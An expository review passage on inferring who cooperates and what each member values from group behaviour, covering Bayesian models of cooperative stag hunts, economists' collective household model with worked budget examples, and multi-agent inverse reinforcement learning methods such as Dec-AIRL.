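Shum and colleagues compared the model with the judgments of 37 people in the United States. They designed nine scenes, each with three hunters, two stags and two hares on a grid. Hunters could move one square or stay put. Hares stood still. Stags ran from nearby hunters, so hunters had to corner them. The rewards were the same as in the example, and the hunters who caught a stag split the 20 points. The first catch ended the game.

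Participants watched each scene a few moves at a time. In the first experiment, they rated how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. They rated three pairs at three moments in each of nine scenes, which gave 81 average ratings. In the second experiment, they predicted each hunter's next move, which gave 216 data points. The researchers used β = 1 for the ratings. They used β = 5 for the predictions because participants had to pick a single move.

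| What people judged | Version of the model | Correlation with people | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is cooperating | All hierarchies, weighted by probability | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Who is cooperating | Best-fitting hierarchy only | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Next move | All hierarchies, weighted by probability | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Next move | Best-fitting hierarchy only | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Next move | Level-K, without joint planning | 0.38 | 0.41 |

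A single move often revealed the team, and sometimes overturned an earlier impression. In one scene, B and C seemed about to corner a stag when C went for a hare at the last moment. In another, A appeared to be following B towards a stag and then turned back for a hare. That reversal changed people's judgments about the team and the model's in the same way.

In one scene, people decided sooner than the model that B and C were a team. The model had given all hierarchies the same starting probability, and it matched people's ratings more closely when the researchers raised that probability for cooperative ones. In the corridor example, an observer who began with a belief of 0.7 would reach 0.83 after A's first step, while the neutral observer reaches 0.68. In general, people's judgments changed more slowly than the model's and were less certain.

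### Simpler explanations

The researchers designed the scenes, so the correlations measure the model's agreement with people's impressions. They can't show that either people or the model would be right about a real team.

The level-K comparison is also a weak test. A Level-1 hunter who expects the others to wander at random will usually take a hare, since they are unlikely to help with the stag. A Level-2 hunter expects the others to take hares and does the same. The level-K model therefore rarely predicts a stag hunt, so almost any model in which hunters sometimes go for a stag together would beat it.

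A more serious alternative is the rule that hunters who move towards the same square are a team. Shum and colleagues acknowledge that teamwork in their scenes required hunters to converge. They varied the layouts to make such shortcuts less useful, but didn't report how well such a rule would have performed.

Ullman, Baker and colleagues made that kind of comparison ten years earlier in *Help or Hinder* (2009). They showed 20 adults short films of a large and a small shape in a maze with a flower and a tree. Viewers judged whether the large shape wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or meant to help or hinder the small one. The researchers compared a planning model with a statistical model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the shapes and how it was changing.

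Overall, the planning and cue models fitted people's judgments about equally well, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.77. The planning model fitted better when the models had to tell helping from hindering, with a correlation of 0.73 against 0.44 for the cue model. The cue model also transferred badly. Its correlation dropped to 0.42 when the researchers fitted it to films without a movable boulder and tested it on films with one. A high overall correlation, like Shum and colleagues' 0.90, therefore does not rule out visual shortcuts. They suggest testing their model in worlds where one agent can open a door for another or block its way, since teammates there need not converge.

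Many real teams don't converge either. In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) modelled agents who sometimes work on a task together and sometimes split it up and work separately. An observer who relied on convergence would miss the second kind of teamwork.

The small number of possible teams also makes the inference easier. There are only 5 ways to divide three hunters into teams, counting a lone hunter as a team of one, and 115,975 ways to divide ten. If each hunter has five moves, a joint planner has 125 combinations at every step for three hunters and nearly ten million for ten. The experiments also limited the model to hierarchies one level deep. A's response to the alliance of B and C has two levels, as cognitive hierarchy theory counts them, so the experiments did not test the kind of plan that most clearly requires nesting.

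Some newer systems use language models to avoid building every hypothesis by hand. *AutoToM* (2025) presents a system that proposes which mental states might matter in a situation, builds a Bayesian model from them and revises it as needed. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), a language model reads the history of an interaction and rates the partner on eight traits from 1 to 7, with a few sentences of evidence for each rating. This second method uses no planning model. It is easier to extend to new situations, but its ratings don't come from a stated assumption about how a partner's goals lead to actions, so it is harder to predict when they will be wrong.

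### Teammates or selfish hunters

An observer can be right that A and B are hunting the stag together and still not know whether they share a goal. Suppose that in the corridor, A cares only about its own 10 points but is sure that B will do its part. Every route to the stag is worth half as much to A as to the team, so A at β = 2 moves towards the stag exactly as often as a joint planner at β = 1. The observer can tell from these moves that A is counting on B's help, but not whether A cares what B gets.

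The stag hunt is a poor game for finding out whether hunters care about each other. If A and B are the only hunters and B is going for the stag, joining in is worth 10 + 10λ to A, where λ is A's altruism level, and the hare is worth 1. A joins in at any altruism level above −0.9, so even quite a spiteful hunter would look like a good teammate. Shum and colleagues accept that agents may plan jointly for reasons other than care for the team, such as their reputation or the prospect of later games.

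A social dilemma is more informative, because a selfish player who expects cooperation does better by competing. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) reports a related contrast in games where actions sometimes misfire, so a partner who meant to cooperate may appear to defect. An agent that inferred its partner's intention had a clear advantage in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but little advantage in the stag hunt. Nobody can gain by exploiting a cooperator in the stag hunt, so misreading the partner's intention matters less.

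### When the rewards are unknown too

All these inferences about teams depend on knowing the rewards. Suppose A walks past a hare and waits beside the stag with B. If the observer knows that A would gladly take a hare and that nobody can catch a stag alone, the observer can infer that A is counting on B. Without knowing what A values, the observer can't rule out that A just dislikes hares or likes that corner of the grid.

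In any game, different combinations of the two unknowns, team membership and individual values, can explain the same moves. If a team's members value different things, their best joint plan maximises the total of their rewards. That plan is also a Nash equilibrium among individuals who each have that total as their own reward, since none of them can raise it by deviating from the plan alone.

Pareto weights are uncertain for a similar reason. In the detour game of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, if the first player usually gives way, that is evidence that the pair favours the second player, but only because the observer knows that each player loses 1 point per step. If the second player lost 1.4 points per step, a pair with equal weights would choose the detour in the same way as a pair with w = 0.4. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assumed that both players' desires were common knowledge and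 left inferring goals and plans jointly to future work.

Researchers often assume they know which agents are a team and infer only the goals. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) assumes that a human and a robot are a team with a joint plan, and infers the plan's goal from their actions and the instructions given. The model's inferences were highly correlated with people's, and instructions greatly sped up the discovery of the true goal. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) assumes instead that each agent pursues its own objective in a Nash equilibrium, and infers a range of plausible objectives for each. If two agents were in fact a team, an observer using this method would have to explain one member's sacrifice as something that member wanted for itself.

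Ullman and colleagues' model was not told the small shape's goal or whether the large shape was helpful or hostile. It could still infer both, because the small shape wanted either the flower or the tree and took no account of the large shape's goals, so its path gave evidence of which one it wanted. The large shape's reward was a multiple of the small shape's expected reward, positive if it was helpful and negative if it was hostile, minus the cost of its own moves. Once the observer had some idea where the small shape was going, a push in that direction looked like help.

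This solution has limits even in the maze. The model assumed that the large shape wanted either to reach an object or to affect the small shape, but not both, so it could not represent someone who likes flowers and also likes their companion. In one film, the large shape pushed the small one a single step towards the flower and then went off to the tree. People saw this as help, but the model did not classify it that way, because the small shape was already so close to the flower that a helper had no need to push it. Also, when every member of a team plans for the team's total reward, a member's path does not show what that member would want alone.

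### Sharing a reward and sharing a plan

Later work examines how a team settles on one goal when several would do. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021) describes the "Imagined We", in which each member imagines that the whole team has a single mind with its own beliefs, desires and intentions. Each member watches what everyone does, infers what "we" intend, and does its part. The members may imagine this mind differently at first. *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation* (2020) showed in a simulated hunt that agents could start from random intentions and still converge on the same one.

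*Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an "Imagined We"* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) compared Imagined We hunters with people and with agents trained by reinforcement learning with a shared reward. Unlike the reward-sharing hunters, people and Imagined We hunters continued to do well when there were more prey or faster prey, because they committed to a single animal. Imagined We hunters could also join human teams without harming performance, but replacing people with reward-sharing hunters made the teams worse.

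Tang and colleagues conclude that people cooperate by committing to a goal together, not merely by sharing rewards. Their experiment supports the view that commitment matters, but it tested reward sharing with only one kind of learning algorithm. Agents with the same reward and a better planning method might commit just as well.

An observer can learn as much from the hunters' failures as from their successes. In one demonstration, three hunters who shared a reward each chased a different animal and caught nothing. Anyone looking for a joint plan would probably have taken them for three individuals. In another, two humans first chased the same animal while a reward-sharing hunter kept chasing a different one. The humans eventually split up too, and an observer who arrived then would have seen no sign that they had been a team.

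## Two people's preferences from one household budget

Economists who study households know that a couple makes decisions together, and they want to find out what each partner values and how much say each one has. This is the reverse of the problem facing an observer of the hunters, who knew what each hunter wanted and had to work out who was on which team. The economists' evidence is usually a budget survey, which records what the household spent on food and heating but not who ate the food.

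The two couples' restaurant choices did not reveal each partner's tastes, because those tastes affected the dinners only through a weighted sum whose weights never changed. In 1988 and 1992, the economist Pierre-André Chiappori showed that a couple's choices can reveal much more when something changes how they divide their money, such as a rise in one partner's wage. His *collective model* has become the most developed method for recovering individual preferences from a group's choices.

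### Three models of a couple

The *unitary model* treats the household as one person with one utility function, which machine learning researchers would call a joint reward. In this model, it makes no difference which partner receives a given sum of money, because it all goes into the same budget and serves the same preferences.

In the *non-cooperative model*, the partners have separate preferences, and each chooses a best response to the other. The resulting Nash equilibrium can be bad for both. Suppose each partner decides how much to put in the heating meter of their shared flat. Each stops paying when another hour of heat is worth less to them than it costs, ignoring what that hour is worth to the other. The flat ends up colder than if they split the cost of every hour of heat worth its cost to them together.

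The collective model also keeps the partners' preferences separate, but assumes that they don't miss such opportunities. Chiappori and Ekeland (2005), in *The Micro Economics of Group Behavior*, state this as an axiom of efficiency: the group never makes a choice if it could afford another that is better for some member and worse for none. The partners may reach their decisions by bargaining, by taking turns or in any other way. Under standard assumptions about preferences, an efficient couple then behaves as if it chose its purchases to maximise

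μ_A U_A + μ_B U_B

within its budget. U_A and U_B are the partners' utilities, and μ_A and μ_B are their Pareto weights, which add up to 1. The weights can depend on prices, on each partner's income and on anything else that affects their influence. If the weights never change, the household is maximising one fixed function, which is the unitary model. The size of a weight still depends on the scale used for the utilities, but if μ_A rises while the scale stays the same, A has gained influence.

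A *distribution factor* is something that shifts power between partners without changing their tastes or the household's budget. Divorce law is a common example. If a new law gives wives more property after a divorce, a wife has less to lose by leaving, so her wishes may count for more even if she stays.

Some goods, such as heating, are public within the household, because both partners benefit from the same purchase. Others, such as food, are private, because one partner can't eat what the other has eaten. An *exclusive good* is a good that only one partner consumes, such as her clothes or his time off work.

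When all goods are private, an efficient couple behaves as if the partners first divided their money and then each spent their own share as they liked. If one partner could get something better for the same money, the couple could switch to it without making the other worse off, so their original choice would not be efficient. The *sharing rule* describes how the division depends on prices, incomes and distribution factors.

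### Finding the shares from the clothes

Suppose a couple has an income of 100. A spends half of A's share on clothes, B spends a quarter of B's, and the rest goes on food. At first A gets 60% of the money. Then a distribution factor changes, and A gets 40%.

| | A's clothes | B's clothes | Food for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gets 60, B gets 40 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| A gets 40, B gets 60 | 20 | 15 | 65 |

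An economist sees the purchases but not the shares. Let a and b be the fractions that A and B spend on clothes, and let s and t be A's share before and after the change. The four clothing figures give four equations:

a × s = 30 and a × t = 20

b × (100 − s) = 10 and b × (100 − t) = 15

The first pair implies that t is two-thirds of s, and the second implies that 100 − t = 1.5(100 − s). Only s = 60 and t = 40 satisfy both conditions, which gives a = 0.5 and b = 0.25. The economist has now inferred both partners' tastes and how they divide the money, using only their purchases.

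The inference depends on the change in power. The first row of the table alone would also fit a household where A gets 50 and spends 60% of it on clothes, while B gets 50 and spends 20%, so taste and influence would be as hard to separate as in the restaurant example.

The solution also assumes that each partner always spends a fixed fraction of their share on clothes. Suppose instead that A first buys 10 of food and then divides the rest equally between clothes and food, while B spends 2.5 on clothes plus a quarter of B's share. If A's share were 70 before the change and 50 after it, the couple would still make exactly the same purchases. The purchases would also fit a couple in which A's share falls only from 60 to 50, but A cuts spending on clothes by the full 10 and B spends half of the extra money on clothes.

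A change in income can rule out this last pair. Suppose that a small shift in power moves an unknown amount d from A to B. A's spending on clothing falls by 0.50 and B's rises by 0.25. Then the household's income rises by 1, of which A gets an unknown part r. A's spending on clothing rises by 0.30 and B's by 0.10. A's change is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6 times as large as the change after the shift in power, so r = 0.6d. Likewise for B, 1 − r = 0.4d. Adding the two equations gives d = 1, so A gets 0.6 of the extra income. A therefore spends 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 of any extra money on clothing, and B spends 0.10/0.40 = 0.25.

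This calculation works without fixed fractions, as long as small changes in a partner's share lead to small and steady changes in what they buy. It recovers how the shares change and how each partner responds, but it can't determine whether A started with 60 or 70, because the household would respond to every change in the same way in either case. Assuming fixed fractions made it possible to determine A's starting amount, because it meant that a partner with no money would buy no clothes.

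### What a couple's purchases can determine

Economists call preferences *identifiable* if perfect knowledge of behaviour would determine them uniquely. Chiappori and Ekeland asked when this holds for the members of a group whose total purchases are known at every price and income. Without further assumptions, those purchases don't identify the members' preferences. Any purchases that fit an efficient group could come from a group that shares everything or from one that shares nothing.

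Knowing which goods are shared isn't enough either. Suppose that all goods are public and that A and B have utilities U_A and U_B. Now imagine a second couple in which each partner slightly resents the other's enjoyment, with utilities

V_A = U_A − εU_B and V_B = U_B − εU_A

where ε is a small positive number. If some alternative were better for both members of the resentful couple, it would also be better for both members of the first couple, because U_A and U_B are each a sum of positive amounts of V_A and V_B. Any choice that is efficient for the first couple is therefore efficient for the resentful one too. The two couples can make the same purchases at every price, with different weights.

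Exclusive goods remove this ambiguity. Suppose only A takes golf lessons and the economist assumes B doesn't care about them. In the resentful version, B would be worse off with every lesson A enjoyed, so the assumption rules that version out. Chiappori and Ekeland proved that if each member has one exclusive good and all other goods are public, everyone's preferences and weights are in general identifiable, however many other goods there are. The economist has still assumed, without evidence from the purchases, that B isn't resentful.

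Affection is just as hard to detect. Economists call A *caring* if A's satisfaction depends on both A's own utility and B's. Any choice that is efficient for two caring partners is also efficient for two partners with the same tastes who don't care about each other, because a change that raised both of their own utilities would please the caring partners too. Chiappori and Ekeland's results on tastes and shares therefore still hold for caring couples, but they don't show how to identify how much the partners care, which is the problem that methods for estimating altruism are meant to solve. Caring couples do avoid very unequal divisions, and some economists have used this as evidence. Economists can also recover how much one partner enjoys the other's free time, provided that each partner has some other exclusive good, such as clothes.

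"In general" means that the result fails only for unusual patterns of weights. One exception is the unitary model, in which the weights are constant. *Empirical issues for the collective model* (Browning, Chiappori and Weiss, 2010) explains why. If A's and B's weights are equal, we can add a little enjoyment of some shared good to A's utility and subtract the same amount from B's without changing the total or anything the couple buys. Exclusive goods don't help, because the shared good isn't exclusive.

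Chiappori and Ekeland (2009) use an explicit formula in *Supplement to "The Micro Economics of Efficient Group Behavior"* to show how changing weights solve the problem. With constant weights, spending on an exclusive good reveals only the product of its owner's taste and weight. If the weights change with income, the household's spending follows a curve as income rises. Dividing the curvature coefficient by the slope coefficient cancels the taste, and doing this for both exclusive goods determines the weights.

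Chiappori and Ekeland found that when goods are private and each member has one exclusive good, the sharing rule is identifiable only up to a term that depends on the prices of the goods both partners consume. In the clothing example, the term is the 10 of food that might belong to either partner. In one version, A has 10 more food but also needs 10 more to be equally satisfied, so A's satisfaction is the same in both versions at every price and income. An economist who chose the wrong version would still correctly predict which partner would gain from a new tax and which would lose.

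In this sense, the missing term is irrelevant to welfare. Browning and colleagues point out that the basic model can identify changes in inequality between partners but not its initial level. In the example, B has 30 of food in one version and only 20 in the other, a difference that matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether B has enough to eat.

The results also apply to groups of more than two. Chiappori and Ekeland (2009), in *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior*, require only that, for each member, there is at least one good that member doesn't consume. For a couple, this is the same as having one exclusive good each. The condition is easier to satisfy in a larger household, since a good that two adults use and a third doesn't can help identify the third adult's preferences.

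### Three methods for real households

Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2026), in *Individual-Level Inequality*, review three ways of applying the collective model to survey data.

The example with small changes in power and income used the *differential method*. Researchers often use time off work as the exclusive good, since surveys record each partner's hours and wages. If time off is private, a rise in A's wage affects B's hours only by changing B's share of the household's money. Economists can therefore trace the sharing rule, up to a constant, by comparing how B's hours respond to A's wage with how they respond to household income.

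Public goods complicate this method because a wage rise may also change how much the couple spends on their children. Researchers can use a distribution factor to offset that effect. They compare situations in which wages differ but spending on children is the same, recover how the partners divide the remaining money, and then work out how much each would pay for a small increase in spending on the children. In an efficient couple, these two amounts add up to the cost of the increase. The method requires wages or prices that vary a lot, and in practice researchers still have to choose a formula for how purchases respond to them.

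The *revealed-preference method* avoids such formulas. It starts with a finite list of purchases and prices, tests every way of dividing the private goods between the partners, and rejects any division that makes either partner's choices inconsistent. Suppose a division has A choosing one basket in January when A could have afforded a second, then choosing the second in June when the first was cheaper. No one with stable preferences would do that, so the division can't be right. For public goods, the method assigns each partner a personal price, and the two prices must add up to the market price.

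Many divisions usually remain possible, so the result is a range for each partner's share. In the first row of the clothing table, A's share must be between 30 and 90, because each partner received at least their own clothes. Prices never change in that example, so requiring consistency doesn't narrow the range. Enough variation in prices can make it narrow. Researchers can narrow it further by assuming that nobody would be better off single or with someone else's partner, which gives useful bounds even with one observation per couple.

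A wide range is also informative because it means that a precise answer from another method probably depends heavily on the formula its users chose, as Cherchye, Cosaert and colleagues (2018) explain in *Individual welfare analysis for collective households*. Chiappori and Ekeland give an example using a standard model of working hours and shared spending. An economist can use its formulas to estimate every taste and weight, but infinitely many other models predict the same behaviour, so even a perfect fit would be no reason to prefer one of them.

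The *preference-similarity method* assumes that women in couples have the same tastes as single women, and likewise for men, so researchers can learn those tastes from single people's purchases. They then look for the division of money between the partners that would explain the couple's purchases, given those tastes. They also estimate how much sharing reduces the amount of each good a couple needs. A couple needs as much of an entirely private good as two single people would, but only half as much of an entirely shared one.

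Later versions need only one good, such as clothing, for which the survey records each person's consumption. They measure how the fraction of the household budget spent on each person's clothes changes as the budget grows. Suppose that for a given percentage rise in the budget, A's fraction rises by 0.03 and B's by 0.02. If the two have similar tastes, A must control 60% of the money and B 40%. But if A's clothing is one and a half times as sensitive to money as B's, equal shares would produce the same figures. The method therefore relies on similar tastes to infer the shares, where the earlier clothing example relied on changes in power. If their tastes differ, the method may mistake that difference for a difference in shares.

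This method would also fail for the couple in the clothing table. Each partner spends a fixed fraction on clothes, so the fractions of the household budget spent on clothes wouldn't change as the budget grew. Even when it works, the simplified method recovers the partners' shares but not their full preferences.

### Evidence against a single household utility

In the late 1970s, the UK replaced a child support system that mostly paid fathers with one that paid mothers. For a family with two children, the new benefit was worth about 8% of a man's earnings. After the change, households spent more on women's and children's clothes relative to men's. In the unitary model, moving the money from one parent to the other should have made no difference.

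Browning and colleagues find this kind of evidence more convincing than simple comparisons between couples. Wives who earn more may also spend more on clothes, but perhaps only because women who like clothes choose to earn more. Parents didn't choose the reform, so differences in taste can't explain its effect as easily. However, some families became richer when it took effect, which complicates the comparison. A South African pension reform provides similar evidence: girls' health improved greatly when a grandmother in the family received the money, but there was no significant effect when a grandfather received it.

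Another test uses price changes. If we compensate one shopper for the purchasing power they lose when prices rise, a small rise in the price of tea should change the amount of coffee they buy by as much as an equal rise in the price of coffee changes the amount of tea. Researchers using Canadian data could not reject this symmetry for single men or single women but strongly rejected it for couples. A Turkish study found the same pattern, except that traditional rural households behaved as if they had one decision-maker.

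### Testing whether couples are efficient

Rejecting the unitary model does not show that couples are efficient. The collective model, which assumes they are, makes its own, weaker predictions. In a couple, a change in the price of tea may also shift power between the partners, so the symmetry between tea and coffee can break down. But the balance of power is a single number, so all the departures from symmetry must come from changes in that number. Testing this requires at least five goods. The Canadian and Turkish couples who failed the unitary test passed this test.

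Distribution factors provide a second test. Suppose a new divorce law leads a couple to spend 4 more on her clothes and 2 less on his. If a change in the local ratio of men to women leads them to spend 2 more on her clothes, then under the collective model they must also spend 1 less on his, because both factors affect spending only through the couple's balance of power. If they don't, the couple could be inefficient, or one of the factors could also affect tastes. With only one distribution factor and no variation in prices, no pattern of household purchases could contradict the model.

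Passing these tests may not show that couples cooperate. *Engel curves of noncooperative households* compares the non-cooperative and collective models when income and distribution factors vary between households but prices do not. In that case, any pattern of purchases that fits the non-cooperative model also fits a collective one. Better evidence has to come from situations where the two models' predictions differ.

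In *Feed the children*, Cherchye, Chiappori and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with 424 married couples in Nairobi. Each partner first chose alone between money for themselves and nutritious meals for one of their children. The partners then made the same choices together, and also decided how to divide the money they kept. There were 11 sets of options, with different budgets and meal prices.

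If the partners cooperate, their joint spending on the child should lie between what each would choose alone. If they don't, each relies on the other's contribution, and the total is typically lower than either would choose alone. The average joint choice lay between the two individual choices, which contradicts the non-cooperative prediction. Husbands choosing alone spent more of the budget on the child's meals than wives did, so a researcher who assumed that mothers always care more about their children's food would have misread these couples' joint choices.

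In their 2026 review, Cherchye and colleagues treat the experiment as strong support for cooperation and note that few studies compare the two models directly. The experiment is good evidence about couples who decide together when both know how much money there is, but in ordinary life partners may not know this.

Other evidence is less favourable to efficiency. Surveys of West African farms found that families didn't divide their resources efficiently between husbands' and wives' plots, and that spouses didn't fully protect each other against bad harvests. Other economists have challenged those conclusions, and work on farm households in Burkina Faso supports efficient consumption. Most laboratory studies of couples playing games for money have found that they don't maximise their total winnings. That result doesn't rule out Pareto efficiency, which allows a couple to accept a smaller total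 if one partner would lose from the larger one. But a British experiment in which couples chose between lotteries did reject Pareto efficiency.

### Inequality that household averages hide

Standard measures of poverty divide a household's resources among its members by a fixed formula. If the members don't share equally, those measures can miss poor people in households that are not poor on average. In the United States, 11% of childless couples were below the household poverty line, but the revealed-preference approach put the individual poverty rate between 15% and 18%. In the United Kingdom, researchers understated inequality in consumption by about half because they ignored differences within households.

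The largest differences in the review come from Malawi. If household members are assumed to share equally, 91% of people there lived on less than $2 a day. Researchers who used preference similarity to estimate each person's share put the figure at about 60% for men, 85% for women and more than 95% for children. If men, women and children responded to money less similarly than the method assumed, some of the apparent gap would reflect different tastes rather than unequal shares.

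A few surveys measure individual spending directly, so their evidence of unequal sharing doesn't depend on such assumptions. In Belgium, women received about 35% of private spending in the quarter of couples where their share was lowest, and about 61% in the quarter where it was highest. In Japan, husbands' private spending was more than twice their wives'. But these Japanese households spent 79% of their money on things they shared, and records of private purchases can't show how much each partner valued those.

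### Hidden income and broken promises

Efficiency is hard to achieve if partners hide money from each other, because a couple can't agree on the best use of income that one of them doesn't know about. Hidden income also distorts the survey data, particularly if one partner answers for both. Suppose the couple in the first row of the clothing table really has 120, but A conceals 20 and spends it on nights out that nobody records. The recorded purchases are unchanged, so an economist would conclude that A gets 60% of the money, when A actually gets two-thirds. Cherchye and colleagues acknowledge that concealment can vary with bargaining power, so collecting more responses wouldn't average out the error.

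A couple may also be unable to make binding promises, even if they share everything they know. Suppose both partners would be happier if A left work for some years to raise their children, as long as A's wishes still counted as much as before. If B can't guarantee that, A may keep the job to avoid losing influence. The couple could divide each year's money efficiently and still not follow the plan they both prefer. An economist who saw only A's working hours might infer that A liked the job.

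Cherchye and colleagues reply that departures from efficiency are usually modest compared with the evidence for it. They use full efficiency as a benchmark and recommend models that follow couples over time. In these models, the Pareto weights can change with each partner's prospects outside the marriage, which addresses the problem of promises more directly than that of hidden money. The reply is also weaker than it sounds, because many of the tests that support efficiency could not have detected non-cooperative behaviour, and the Nairobi experiment gave couples no chance to hide the money they were dividing.

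## Learning one joint reward or one reward per agent

Engineers who study robots, traffic or computer games usually have a fuller record than a household budget survey, because theirs shows every action by every member of the group. Each member's values can still be hard to recover from it, since people on a team don't always act for themselves. A worker who steps back from a conveyor belt may want to avoid a collision or do a colleague a favour, or may be tired.

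Multi-agent IRL methods mostly learn either a joint reward for the whole team or a separate reward function for each agent. The second approach requires an assumption about how the agents respond to each other.

### Four traffic signals

*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues, 2010) introduced the problem with a simulation of four traffic signals, two of them near a highway. Each signal is an agent that controls one intersection. It registers whether traffic is low, medium or high for each of four combinations of directions, and gives one combination a green light. A central controller tries to maximise a weighted sum of the four signals' rewards, and could give more weight to the signals near the highway.

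The method looks for rewards that make each demonstrated action at least as good as any alternative. A reward of zero everywhere would meet this condition, so the method chooses the reward that gives the demonstrated actions the largest advantage over the second-best ones, with a penalty for large rewards. The researchers set the weights equal instead of inferring them.

Each signal can be in 81 situations, so the four together can be in about 43 million, too many to handle at once. The researchers therefore learned each signal's reward separately, from about 15,000 examples, and combined the rewards afterwards.

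Later papers describe the demonstrators as a team. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) says that the demonstrators maximised a joint reward function, and *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) classifies the original work as a cooperative game. The original paper's abstract calls the agents' behaviour "uncoordinated", but its mathematics assumes that a central controller chose their actions.

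In the traffic experiment, the demonstrators were not coordinated. The researchers wrote a fixed list of rules for each signal, such as giving north–south traffic a green light whenever it was heavy. Each signal responded only to the traffic at its own intersection. The researchers introduced the joint goal only after the inference, by adding up the four rewards. In a shorter version of the paper, Natarajan and colleagues also described a small test in which a central controller directed the demonstrators, moving them towards the middle of a 5 × 5 grid.

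The learned policy grew closer to the demonstrators' rules as the number of examples increased to about 8,000. With more examples, it moved away from those rules and handled traffic better. The number of waiting vehicles rose sharply under the original rules but stayed nearly constant under the learned policy. Natarajan and colleagues took this as proof that they had learned the correct reward.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the demonstrators were lists of rules with no reward function, which left no correct reward to compare the learned one with. The method also chooses a reward that makes the demonstrated actions optimal, so no other policy should score higher under that reward. The improvement more likely came from the learner picking at random among the good actions, which rotated the green light, while the original rules kept serving the same queue first.

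### Two people sorting onions

*Dec-AIRL* (Suresh, Gui and Doshi, 2023) used a joint reward to teach a robot to take one person's place in a team of two. The human demonstrators worked in four pairs, standing on opposite sides of a conveyor and sorting artificial onions. They put blemished onions in a bin and good ones back on the belt. Each pair sorted ten batches of ten onions. Two depth cameras recorded them, and software turned the video into about 25,000 examples, each consisting of a situation and a joint action.

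In the model, each sorter's situation consists of the locations of the onion and the sorter's hand, whether the onion looks good or bad, and whether both sorters are reaching for the belt at once. Each sorter can look for an onion, pick it up, inspect it, put it back, bin it or wait. The model assumes both want to maximise a shared reward, which depends on both sorters' situations and actions.

To learn this reward, the researchers trained two neural networks against each other. The *generator* produces behaviour for a simulated pair of sorters, and the *discriminator* is trained to distinguish that behaviour from the recordings. The discriminator's score serves as the common reward, which the generator is trained to raise. Another network evaluates the pair's full situation during training, but each simulated sorter acts only on what that sorter could observe. Training produces a common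 reward and two policies, one of which can control a robot.

The researchers compared their method, Dec-AIRL, with MA-AIRL, which learns one reward per agent, and Co-GAIL, which imitates a team without recovering a reward. They also tested all three in a simulation where a robot arm fed a patient and another trained program provided the demonstrations. A clash means that both sorters reached for the belt at once, or that the robot touched the patient somewhere other than the mouth.

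| Measure | Demonstrator | Dec-AIRL | MA-AIRL | Co-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clashes in 2,304 sorting situations | | 27 | 96 | 153 |
| Steps to feed the patient | 24.5 | 35 | 131.2 | 164.5 |
| Clashes while feeding | 4 | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| Total reward for feeding | 148.6 | 143.2 | 108 | 91.4 |

These results don't show that a joint reward describes the sorters better than separate rewards would. MA-AIRL and Co-GAIL also assumed that the robot knew everything about the other agent's situation. Without that knowledge, a robot that wrongly expects its partner to bin an onion may put its own back on the belt just as the partner does the same. Suresh and colleagues attribute most of their method's advantage to avoiding this assumption, and a method with separate rewards could avoid it too.

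They then ran five sessions of ten onions each with a real robot arm and a human partner. On average, the team binned three of every four blemished onions with Dec-AIRL and three of every five with MA-AIRL, a difference of about one onion per session. Two people working together binned them all.

A joint reward also can't show disagreement within the team. Suppose two sorters decide together whether to take a second look at a doubtful onion. One values a second look at 2 because she hates to let a bad onion through, and the other values it at −2 because it slows him down. If they weigh their wishes equally and choose noisily, they look again half the time, so a joint reward fitted to their behaviour gives a second look a value of zero. This implies that the team is indifferent to second looks, although both members care about them. A robot that replaced either sorter and used this reward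 would look again half the time, whichever sorter it worked with.

This limitation matters more when a team's membership changes. *Open Human-Robot Collaboration using Decentralized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends Dec-AIRL to such teams by combining the situations of whoever is present, but it still learns a common reward. If the sorter who hated second looks went home, the other would look again 88% of the time at β = 1. Knowing how many people were present would not be enough to predict this change, because it depends on which sorter left.

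### A different inference for each equilibrium

*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) gives each of two players a separate reward function. Given the players' policies, the method works out which pairs of reward functions could explain them. The answer depends on the *solution concept*, the rule that decides which policies count as a solution to the game. The paper treats each of five concepts as a separate inference problem. Lin and colleagues say that the players' actions cannot reveal which concept applies, so the observer has to know it.

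For example, suppose an observer sees two people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and doesn't know the payoffs. The table shows what the observer would conclude under each concept. In a *correlated equilibrium*, players can follow a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and nobody gains by disobeying it.

| Solution concept | What the observer concludes from mutual cooperation |
|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy | No other outcome gives the pair a higher total |
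| Coordination equilibrium | No other outcome is better for either player |
| Adversarial equilibrium | Neither player could gain by defecting alone, and neither would lose if the other defected |
| Nash equilibrium with the highest total | Neither could gain by defecting alone, and no other Nash equilibrium has a higher total |
| Correlated equilibrium with the highest total | Neither could gain by defecting alone, and no other correlated equilibrium has a higher total |

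With the payoffs used earlier, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and a lone defector gets 5, only the first conclusion is true. An observer who assumed any of the other concepts would infer that neither player had an incentive to defect, although each could have gained 2 by doing so.

The first concept is the right one for a team that maximises its total reward, but it reveals the least about the individual members. It requires only that the chosen joint action has the highest total value, so it constrains the sum of the two reward functions but not how that sum is divided. Lin and colleagues divide it using a *prior*, the observer's expectations about the rewards before seeing any behaviour. They choose the most probable pair of reward functions that fits what the players did.

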